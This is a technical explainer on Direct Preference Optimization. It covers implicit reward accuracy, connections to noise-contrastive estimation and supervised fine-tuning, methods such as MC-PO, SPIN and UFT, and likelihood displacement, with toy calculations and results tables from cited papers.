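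In the simplified model, where each complete response has its own logit, the gradients of log pi(y_w) and log pi(y_l) both subtract the current probability of every response, so these terms cancel in the difference. The update therefore raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. Starting from the reference model, raising A's logit by 0.5 and lowering C's by 0.5 gives probabilities of (0.34, 0.31, 0.25, 0.10). B and D gain a little probability only because C loses more than A gains.

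### When both responses become less likely

A step on a single pair always raises the probability of the chosen response in that simplified model. But real responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. Suppose that, with beta = 0.1, training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 5. Their implicit rewards are -0.2 and -0.5, so the margin is 0.3. The table compares this outcome with others that have the same margin.

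| Change in log pi(y_w) | Change in log pi(y_l) | Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| +3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.554 |
| +1 | -2 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.554 |
| -2 | -5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.554 |

In the last row, the chosen response has kept 14 percent of its original probability and the rejected one less than 1 percent. In the second row, the chosen response has become 20 times as likely. The loss is the same in both rows because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin therefore cannot tell these outcomes apart. The fall in the chosen response's probability in the last row is an instance of likelihood displacement.

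More pairs do not necessarily remove the ambiguity. Suppose the data compare every pair among A, B and C but never include D, and the policy gives the four responses their optimal probabilities of 0.50, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.09. Halving the probabilities of A, B and C and giving the difference to D raises D, which nobody has judged, to about 0.55. The implicit rewards of A, B and C all fall by the same amount, so the margins and the loss do not change. The formula for pi* does rule this policy out, since D's reward would have to be far higher than the one assumed, but the loss contains no information about D's reward. Comparisons that include D would remove the ambiguity, but a dataset can include only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

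### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models that are now old and small. In the film-review experiment, they did 22 training runs with GPT-2 large, varying how far each method could move from the reference model. They used four values of beta between 0.05 and 5 for DPO, and four target divergences for its main competitor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when they trained PPO on the sentiment classifier that defined the true reward.

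The experiments on summarizing Reddit posts started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared each method's output with human-written summaries. DPO won about 61 percent of these comparisons and PPO 57 percent, each at its best sampling temperature. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve the starting model. In direct comparisons between the two methods, people preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO 26 percent.

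Comparing DPO with SFT on the chosen summaries is a better test of whether rejected responses are useful than comparing it with PPO, because PPO also learns from rejected responses, through its reward model. DPO and SFT started from the same model, but only DPO used the rejected summaries. The chosen summaries came from a model much like the one being trained, so the model could learn little by imitating them. Here the contrast between better and worse summaries evidently carried information that the better summaries alone did not. The result doesn't predict what would happen if the chosen responses came from a much stronger model, where imitation has more to offer.

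The dialogue experiment adds some support. With no SFT model available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. By GPT-4's judgment, DPO improved on the dataset's chosen responses. The only other method that did about as well generated 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. However, a win rate doesn't show whether a model improved because good responses became more likely or because bad ones became less likely. The comparisons also didn't include a DPO run with arbitrary responses in place of the rejected ones, which would show how much the content of the rejected responses mattered.

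### How well the implicit reward ranks new responses

The DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". If so, the implicit reward should rank responses that were not in the training data about as well as a separately trained, or explicit, reward model does. An explicit reward model is usually the same language model with one added layer that computes a score from the hidden representation, the model's internal summary of the prompt and response. Researchers measure accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward.

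In an early comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained DPO's implicit reward and explicit reward models from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training source, the explicit model was ahead in 52 percent of experiments, roughly a tie. On pairs from other sources, it was ahead in over 90 percent, but the gaps were modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at most.

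In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of reward model using the same data, loss and starting model. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
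|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Same source, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward does worst where the content resembles the training data but the wording differs. After training on mathematics, it does barely better than chance on a second mathematics dataset. The ranking reverses when chat-trained models are tested on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not explain why. The 11-point gap on new chat pairs also conflicts with the tie that Lin and colleagues found. They tuned the learning rate and number of training passes separately for each kind of model, which may explain part of the disagreement.

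Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on specific tokens. Training an explicit reward model on one response changes the reward of another to the extent that their hidden representations, which tend to reflect meaning, are similar. With the implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the two responses contain the same tokens. The simplified softmax model is the extreme case, because a DPO step there changes only the logits of the chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues similarly prove that, for single-token responses whose hidden representations stay fixed during training, the difference in implicit reward between two tokens absent from the training data never changes, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50 percent.

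For longer responses, lowering the implicit reward of a rejected response can fail to lower it for another response with the same meaning, and can even raise it. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether a model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected responses were four ways of disagreeing. Both the implicit and explicit reward models learned these perfectly, and the explicit one also ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit one ranked only 2 percent of the paraphrased pairs correctly, because it almost always scored disagreement higher when the wording was new. However, these eight fixed sentences were much less varied than a real preference dataset, and the gap between the two models was only 6 points on paraphrased chat responses, compared with 98 points here.

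In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) also found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model. They tested reward models on prompts that call for a particular style, with four answers that differ in features such as formality and length. The reward model from the Tülu 3 family picked the more fitting answer in 62.7 percent of pairs. The implicit reward of the family's DPO model, built on the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, did so in 55.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. Zhou and Li used finished models rather than training both kinds in the same way, so other differences in training may contribute to the gap. The task is also hard, as the best of the 24 reward models they tested reached only 70 percent.

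*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward was competitive at choosing the best of several complete solutions but fell behind an explicit reward model at checking individual steps. A preference label covers a whole response and doesn't mark the step that went wrong, which may explain the gap.

Ranking errors matter most when developers use the reward to label new data. Lin and colleagues had Gemma 2B generate new responses, labelled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward, and ran DPO again on the resulting pairs. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was 10.1 percent after the initial DPO training. After two rounds, it was 13.9 percent with the explicit reward and 11.1 percent with the implicit one.

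Accurate ranking does not guarantee good responses. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes through a graph. The chosen route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to its start, and the rejected route was not. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 percent of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0 percent. Yet the policy never generated a valid cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on. They prove that a policy can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin delta without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(delta/beta). For a margin of 0.3 and beta = 0.1, that factor is about 20. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy can rank perfectly and still find one only about once in 50 million.

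## Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning as a special case

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses uses no rejected responses, but its gradient still lowers the probability of some responses. Under certain conditions, a loss that uses rejected responses has the same gradient or the same optimum as SFT. Some researchers also describe DPO as a form of maximum likelihood, or SFT as a form of DPO's reward learning. Ordinary preference training only partly meets the conditions for these claims.

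### The negative part of the likelihood gradient

The softmax gradient takes the same form for any score s(y) that a model gives a response, not only for a logit. With p(y) = exp(s(y))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s(y)) over all responses, it is

gradient of log p(y) = gradient of s(y) - average over y' from p of (gradient of s(y')).

Maximum likelihood thus raises the scores of the data and lowers the scores of the model's own output. In the four-answer example, starting from the reference model, the data raise the logits of A, B, C and D by 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the negative part lowers them by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. C falls, whether or not anyone rejected it, because the model produces it four times as often as it occurs in the chosen pool.

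A language model computes the negative part exactly for each token, because the softmax sums over the whole vocabulary. When the scores belong to complete responses, the sum has too many terms to compute, so researchers estimate it from samples. Those samples enter the loss as responses whose scores should be lowered, the same role that rejected responses have in DPO.

### Telling data from noise

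Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) in 2010 as a way to fit such a model without computing Z. For each data example, it draws K noise samples from a known distribution q and trains a classifier to tell data from noise. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) gives the classifier's probability that y is data as

h(y) = u(y)/(u(y) + K), where u(y) = exp(s(y) - gamma)/q(y).

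Here gamma is a learned number that replaces log Z. Training maximizes log h on the data and log(1 - h) on the noise.

The best classifier gives y odds equal to its probability under the data divided by K · q(y). The odds in the formula are u(y)/K, so at the optimum exp(s(y) - gamma) equals the data distribution. With the reference model as the noise and K = 1, answer A is 2.5 times as common in the chosen pool as in the noise, so its odds are 2.5. Multiplying these odds by its noise probability of 0.2 gives 0.5, its share of the chosen pool. Another noise distribution would change the odds but not this product. The optimum is therefore the same as for SFT, provided the noise can produce every response in the data.

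With finite training, the choice of noise matters a great deal. Models trained against unstructured noise often underfit badly because the classification is too easy, according to *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014). The paper considers using a fresh copy of the model as the noise after every step. The classifier then gives every response a probability of 1/2, and the expected gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) adds that a fixed noise distribution still gives a valid estimator, but its updates only approach the likelihood gradient as the number of noise samples per data example grows.

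A further difficulty with language models is that each prompt has its own normalizing constant. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) analyses a ranking version in which the model must pick the data example out of several candidates for the same prompt. The constant then cancels, as Z(x) does in DPO. Ma and Collins show that this version converges to the right parameters under weaker assumptions than the classification version.

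Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024) show in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* that ranking NCE is also maximum likelihood with a sampled estimate of Z. They prove that ranking NCE is a special case of contrastive divergence (Hinton, 2002), which starts from a data example, takes a few random steps towards responses with high probability under the model, and uses the endpoint as the negative example. *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020) explains that the endpoints become more like real data as training proceeds, which keeps the classification difficult.

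### MC-PO: choosing rejected responses by their implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, apply this theory to DPO. They define the distribution

p(y) = mu(y) · exp(r(y))/Z,

where r is DPO's implicit reward and mu is the distribution that supplies the candidates for rejection. They fit p to the chosen responses by maximum likelihood, and estimate Z from the chosen response y_0 and M candidates. The loss is

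-log(exp(r(y_0)) / (exp(r(y_0)) + exp(r(y_1)) + ... + exp(r(y_M)))).

With one candidate, this is exactly the DPO loss.

However, the likelihood in this argument is that of p, which is usually not the policy. If mu is the reference model, p is proportional to pi_ref^(1 - beta) · pi^beta. This equals the policy only at beta = 1, where DPO's optimum is the chosen pool, as it is for SFT. At beta = 0.1, even a large change in the policy changes p only a little, so fitting p to the chosen pool moves the policy much further from the reference model than SFT would. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a related distinction between NCE, which trains a model to tell data from noise, and a DPO-style loss, which trains it to do so better than a reference model does.

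If rejected responses are samples for estimating Z, better sampling should improve training. Chen and colleagues' method, MC-PO, picks the rejected response as follows:

1. Take a prompt with its chosen response and a set of candidates prepared before training.
2. Compute the implicit reward of each response under the current policy.
3. Give each response a weight proportional to exp(r).
4. Draw one response at random with these weights and use it as the rejected response in the DPO loss.

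Suppose beta is 0.1. Since training began, the log-probabilities of the chosen response and the first candidate have risen by 10, the second candidate's has not changed, and the third's has fallen by 20. The implicit rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and -2, and the weights are about 0.41, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.02. Of the three candidates, the first is the most likely to be drawn, and it is a hard negative because training has made it more likely. As written, the procedure can also draw the chosen response, and a pair of identical responses has no gradient. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, all weights are equal at first, so the choice is uniformly random.

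The theory supports this procedure only loosely. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimated gradient of log Z is unbiased if the candidates come from p. But p is mu reweighted by exp(r), so p and mu agree only if every response has the same implicit reward, as it does at the start of training.

The experiments used two models already fine-tuned on demonstrations, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained them further on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from various language models. The top-ranked response was the chosen one. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was trained on six of its own responses per prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter model picked the best as the chosen response. All ten baselines used a random one of the remaining responses as the rejected response. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 in percent, as judged by another language model and averaged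 over three runs. CPO and SimPO are variants of DPO without a reference model.

| Starting model | Test | DPO | Best baseline | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 | 25.1 (DPO) | 30.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 42.0 | 49.7 (CPO) | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 | 33.7 (DPO) | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 60.3 | 60.7 (SimPO) | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 | 65.3 (CPO) | 66.9 |
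| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 | 77.9 (CPO) | 76.7 |

MC-PO came first in five of the six comparisons. Its gains over DPO were largest on Mistral but also least certain there, because DPO's results had standard deviations of 7 and 12 points. The gains were smaller for the Instruct model, whose candidates all came from the same model and so probably differed less.

In further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, always taking the candidate with the lowest weight gave poor and erratic results, and sampling by weight did better than always taking the candidate with the highest. Increasing the number of rejected responses from one to three raised MC-PO's win rate on Arena-Hard from 63.8 to 66.2 percent. With random selection, the win rate rose only from 60.3 to 61.2 percent. Pairing the chosen response with every candidate in ordinary DPO took four times as long and reached 59.6 percent.

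Hard negatives can also be too close to the chosen response. Chen and colleagues switched two tokens in a copy of the chosen response and added the copy to each set of candidates. When DPO always used this copy as the rejected response, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1 percent, compared with 24 percent under random selection and 29 percent with MC-PO. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues (2025) also proposed an online variant that generates new responses during training, and reported further improvement.

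These results show that the choice of rejected response matters, but not that the rejected response serves to estimate Z. The negatives in the theory are unjudged samples, whereas those in the experiments lost to a better response and so also carry information from the ranking.

### When the negative term averages to zero

The connection to SFT is more direct when rejected responses are unjudged samples from the current policy. Since the gradient of log pi(y) is the gradient of pi(y) divided by pi(y),

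sum over y of pi(y) · (gradient of log pi(y)) = sum over y of (gradient of pi(y)) = gradient of 1 = 0.

Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples therefore has no effect on average. In the four-answer example, the reference model produces C 40 percent of the time. Lowering the probability of a sampled C reduces C's logit by 0.6, and lowering that of any other sampled answer raises C's logit by 0.4. The average change in C's logit is -0.4 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.

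If all pairs have equal weight and training draws new rejected samples from the current policy after every update, the rejected-response terms average to zero and only the SFT gradient remains. This holds for the log-difference loss at any alpha. Individual updates still lower the probability of particular responses, and a larger alpha makes them noisier. Once the policy differs from the model that produced the samples, the rejected-response terms no longer average to zero.

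At its first step, DPO meets the condition exactly if the rejected responses are plain samples from the reference model. Every pair then has a weight of 1/2, so the expected update is beta/2 times the SFT update. For Chen and colleagues' loss with M rejected responses, the factor is beta · M/(M + 1).

After the first step, the weight sigma(r_l - r_w) is larger for rejected responses that have gained probability relative to the reference model. The negative term therefore pushes their probability down more than that of other rejected responses, even if the samples come from the current policy. This pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

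### Online DPO and self-play

Pan and colleagues analyse this case, with fixed chosen responses and rejected responses sampled from the current policy throughout training. They replace sigma(u) with its approximation near zero, 1/2 + u/4. The constant 1/2 leaves the SFT gradient, and the other part adds a KL penalty:

gradient of the DPO loss ≈ (beta/2) · gradient of (SFT loss + (beta/2) · KL(pi || pi_ref)).

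The approximation requires small margins, and a small beta alone does not guarantee them. At a margin of 1, the approximation gives a weight of 0.25 instead of the exact 0.27, but at a margin of 3 it gives -0.25 instead of 0.05. Even at beta = 0.1, responses of several hundred tokens can reach a margin of 3.

The strength of the KL penalty is less certain than the SFT term. The term u/4 also changes the weights of the chosen responses, and this effect is of the same order in beta as the penalty. Pan and colleagues treat it as an error in the size of the SFT term. But when the policy matches the chosen pool, the effect has the same size and direction as the KL term, so the pull towards the reference model is twice as strong as in the formula.

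Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after SFT. They trained it on the best available response to each UltraFeedback prompt, either by further SFT or by DPO with the model's own current output as the rejected response. The table also includes their ordinary DPO run, which used the same chosen responses but took the worst available response as the rejected one. The tests cover chat, general knowledge, following explicit instructions, truthfulness and mathematics.

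| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO against current output | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO against worst response | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The scores for SFT and for DPO against current output differ by less than one point on four tests and by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. On the Open Assistant 2 dataset, the largest difference is 0.6 points. These results support the approximation, although similar scores don't prove that the two methods produce the same distribution.

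*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which repeats such training in rounds. The chosen responses come from human-annotated data, and the previous round's model generates the rejected ones and serves as the reference. The first step of each round is therefore the same as an SFT step, except that its size may differ. Replacing the reference model each round removes the lasting pull towards the original model.

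The SPIN paper proves that training converges only when the model's distribution matches the human data, which is also the optimum of SFT. It still reports gains on several benchmarks and better results than models trained with additional human data or AI feedback. Since SPIN and SFT have the same target, any advantage over SFT on the same data must come from how training approaches that target with limited data and computation. The fixed target also limits how good the model can become. *SPACE* (2025) uses noise-contrastive estimation to stabilize this kind of self-play.

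### SFT as implicit reward learning

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue from SFT towards DPO, claiming that SFT, like DPO, learns an implicit reward. They start from an objective that combines a divergence between the policy's output and the demonstrations with beta · KL(pi || pi_ref). The first term is an f-divergence, which averages a convex function f of the ratio between two distributions. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is one example.

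They turn this objective into a search over rewards. Each reward r has an optimal policy, for which the regularized objective has the value beta · log Z. A function f*, the convex conjugate of f, determines how the rewards of the demonstrations count. For total variation, they use f*(t) = t, so the search maximizes

(average of r over the demonstrations) - beta · log Z.

When we substitute r = beta · log(pi/pi_ref) + beta · log Z, the log Z terms cancel, leaving the average of beta · log(pi/pi_ref). The reference model is fixed, so log pi_ref is constant with respect to pi, and maximizing this average is the same as supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

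The substitution is correct, but the reference to total variation is not, because the conjugate of total variation equals t only for t between -1/2 and 1/2. The proof first restricts the reward to permitted values and then drops the restriction. Under the restriction, the optimal rewards of two responses could differ by at most 1, so their ratios pi/pi_ref could differ by a factor of at most exp(1/beta), or about 2.7 at beta = 1. Matching the chosen pool in the four-answer example requires a factor of 10 between A and C.

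Without the restriction, f*(t) = t corresponds to a different divergence, which is zero if the policy matches the demonstrations exactly and infinite otherwise. The KL term then has no effect on the optimum, because only one policy avoids an infinite penalty. SFT is thus a limiting case of this reward search, in which the policy must match the data however far that moves it from the reference model.

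Wang, Cheng and colleagues infer from the missing KL term that SFT moves the model too far, and recommend a lower learning rate. They lowered it from the usual 2 · 10^-5 to 5 · 10^-6 for Llama 3 8B and 10^-6 for Mistral 7B, then applied DPO with unchanged settings. The table gives win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for response length.

| Model and test | Usual rate | Lower rate |
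|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SFT only, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3, SFT and DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3, SFT and DPO, Arena-Hard | 19.7 | 21.1 |
| Mistral, SFT only, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO, Arena-Hard | 11.7 | 21.6 |

The benefit appears mainly after DPO. When SimPO replaced DPO, Llama 3 improved from 23.5 to 28.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2, but Mistral fell from 22.6 to 14.9 on Arena-Hard. The models trained at the usual learning rate were public checkpoints from another group, so other differences in training may have contributed. A lower learning rate keeps a short run close to its starting point but, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't change the optimum.

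Wang, Cheng and colleagues also tried losses derived from two other divergences, which still restrain the policy. AlpacaEval 2 scores were slightly worse after SFT but better after DPO. Mistral's score after DPO rose from 21.5 percent to 23.1 with one loss and 23.6 with the other, and Llama 3's rose from 19.4 percent to 20.1 and 19.6.

### Training both stages with one loss

Wang, Cheng and colleagues got poor results when they trained a model on the sum of the SFT and DPO losses. When they alternated the two kinds of training instead, the first three rounds of DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 8, 12 and 13 percent, and the SFT round after each brought it back to about 5 percent. The two losses can therefore favour different responses even if both learn the same form of implicit reward.

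Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *UFT*, report more success with a single loss for both kinds of data. They assign every demonstration a score of 1 and minimize

(sigma(beta · log(pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x))) - 1)^2.

Responses in preference data keep their own scores between 0 and 1, so a response scored below 1/2 should become less likely than it was under the reference model.

Wang, Bi and colleagues argue heuristically that this loss can replace SFT because both losses increase the probability of the demonstrations. The gradients give a more exact comparison: at the first step, the update is beta/4 times the SFT update. As a demonstration's implicit reward rises, its update shrinks, to less than half the initial size at a reward of 1. They credit the method's results to minimizing the KL divergence from the pretrained model, but the loss contains no KL penalty and only weakens the updates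 on demonstrations that have already gained probability.

Models trained on 20,000 demonstrations alone scored about the same with UFT as with SFT. On six older benchmarks, Mistral 7B averaged 64.3 with UFT and 63.2 with SFT, while Qwen 32B averaged 78.2 with UFT and 77.9 with SFT. On six newer benchmarks, Mistral averaged 30.1 with UFT and 29.9 with SFT, while Qwen averaged 48.7 with UFT and 48.9 with SFT.

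The gap widened when they added 20,000 scored responses. On the newer benchmarks, Mistral averaged 32.8 with UFT and at most 29.2 with SFT followed by DPO or either of two other preference methods. Most of this gain came from IFEval, where UFT scored 46 and the sequential methods at most 27. But the sequential runs had gone badly wrong. SFT alone gave answers averaging 908 in length and a win rate of 8 percent on AlpacaEval, and adding DPO raised the length to 5,654 and cut the win rate to 1 percent. UFT's advantage on Mistral may therefore be due more to these poor baselines than to the benefit of a shared loss.

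### What a rejection adds

The zero-expectation identity makes it possible to separate the evidence in rejected responses from what SFT already does. If all pairs have equal weight, the average update of the logits in the softmax model is proportional to pi_w - pi_l, which can be split into

(pi_w - pi) + (pi - pi_l).

The first difference is the SFT update. The second is zero when the rejected responses are plain samples from the policy. The table shows both differences for the four-answer example, starting from the reference model.

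| Answer | SFT update | Added by rejected pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| C | -0.3 | -0.2 | -0.5 |
| D | -0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

The rejected pool adds downward pressure on the probability of C, which labellers reject more often than the model produces it. It also cancels the SFT update on D, even though no one has judged that response.

On-policy responses can also provide such evidence if someone judges them. Suppose the reference model writes two independent answers to each prompt and labellers reject C whenever it appears. C appears in 64 percent of pairs, so it makes up 0.64 of the rejected responses but only 0.4 of the model's output. The rejected responses then lower C's logit by a further 0.24 on average, whereas without the labels their average effect would be zero.

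Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this evidence can matter in practice. With the same chosen responses, DPO against the worst response scored higher than SFT on all five tests, by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. A reward model had ranked the responses. Many of them came from other models, so the rejected ones were not specifically errors made by the model being trained. When Pan and colleagues used better responses as the rejected ones, DPO fell below SFT on AlpacaEval 2 but stayed ahead on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

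## Why preferred responses can lose probability

When training lowers the probability of a rejected response, the total probability of all other responses rises by the same amount. During DPO, however, the chosen response often becomes less likely too. The loss can still decrease, because it depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. The chosen response becomes less likely because of how the model computes probabilities.

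### One pair with independent logits

In the simplified model, each response has its own logit. The table shows how each of two updates to the reference model changes the four answers.

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| A's logit up by 0.5, C's down by 0.5 | 0.339 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.103 |
| Step of size 1 that only pushes C down | 0.249 | 0.414 | 0.224 | 0.113 |

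The paired update is the DPO step described earlier, with A chosen and C rejected. It increases A's probability for any step size and starting probabilities, because A's logit is the only one that rises.

Without a chosen answer, the negative gradient lowers C's logit by 0.6 and raises every other logit by that answer's current probability. B was the most likely alternative to C, so its probability grows the most, by a factor of 1.38, compared with 1.25 for A and 1.13 for D. Labellers prefer A to B in this example, but the gradient for these two answers depends only on their current probabilities.

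The chosen response's probability must also rise when responses have several tokens, as long as each context (the prompt plus the tokens so far) has its own logits. The upward and downward pushes cancel on the tokens the two responses share before they diverge. At the first token that differs, the update is the paired one from the table. After that, the two responses have separate contexts, so the chosen response's tokens receive only upward pushes.

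When training uses several pairs, a response chosen in one of them can still lose probability. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, and each comparison raises the winner's logit by 1 and lowers the loser's by 1. B's logit ends up unchanged, while A's rises and C's falls. B's probability drops from 0.3 to 0.275 because A gains more probability than C loses. With a single pair, the chosen response can lose probability only if responses share parameters, as they do in every real language model.

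### How shared parameters lower the chosen response

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

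The cause is easiest to see when each response is a single token. A language model turns the prompt into a vector h, the hidden representation. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector w_z of the same length, and its logit is the inner product of w_z and h. The gradient of log p(y_w) - log p(y_l) with respect to h is w_w - w_l, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. A DPO step moves h in that direction, which changes each token's logit in proportion to the inner product of w_z and w_w - w_l.

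Suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative an answer is and one for how emphatic it is. "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" is the rejected one. The numbers are invented, and h starts at (1.5, -3).

| Answer | Vector | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | 0.786 | 0.715 | 0.269 |
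| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | 0.175 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (-1, 0) | 0.039 | 0.263 | 0.730 |

"No" minus "Never" is (-1, -1), which points towards less negative and less emphatic answers. Each step of size 1 lowers the logit of "No" by 1, lowers the logit of "Never" by 3, and raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. The logit gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows by 2 with each step, so the loss keeps falling. After two steps, the model usually answers "Yes".

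The example keeps the token vectors fixed. Training normally changes them too, which pushes "No" up, as the paired update does when logits are independent. The lengths of the vectors determine which of the two effects is stronger. Razin and colleagues analyse both together and show that the chosen token's log-probability rises less, or falls more, the more closely its vector aligns with the rejected token's. The same happens when the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors.

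They observed such shifts in real models. Each prompt stated an opinion, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, each on a different prompt.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
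|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

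When the chosen and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability that the chosen answer lost went to other spellings of it. When they had similar meanings, some of that probability went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Other researchers had attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. These experiments used one prompt and one-token answers, so the number of examples or tokens cannot be the reason, and the results were similar for models that skipped the SFT stage.

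### A score for similar pairs

In longer responses, the similarity of the contexts also matters. When training lowers a rejected token's probability, it changes that token's vector, which changes the token's logit in every other context. The change in logit is proportional to the inner product of the two contexts' hidden representations. Lowering the rejected response's probability therefore also affects the chosen response where their contexts have similar representations.

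Razin and colleagues turned this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

CHES = (inner product of H_w and H_l) - (inner product of H_w with itself).

If H_w is (3, 1), a rejected response with H_l = (4, 2) gives a score of 14 - 10 = 4, and one with H_l = (-1, 3) gives 0 - 10 = -10. The theory predicts more displacement for the first pair. In the exact formula, each inner product between two positions has a coefficient between -2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions there. These coefficients were mostly positive, so the score sets them all to 1. The theory also assumes that training can adjust each hidden representation separately, and it covers only the direction of change at a given moment.

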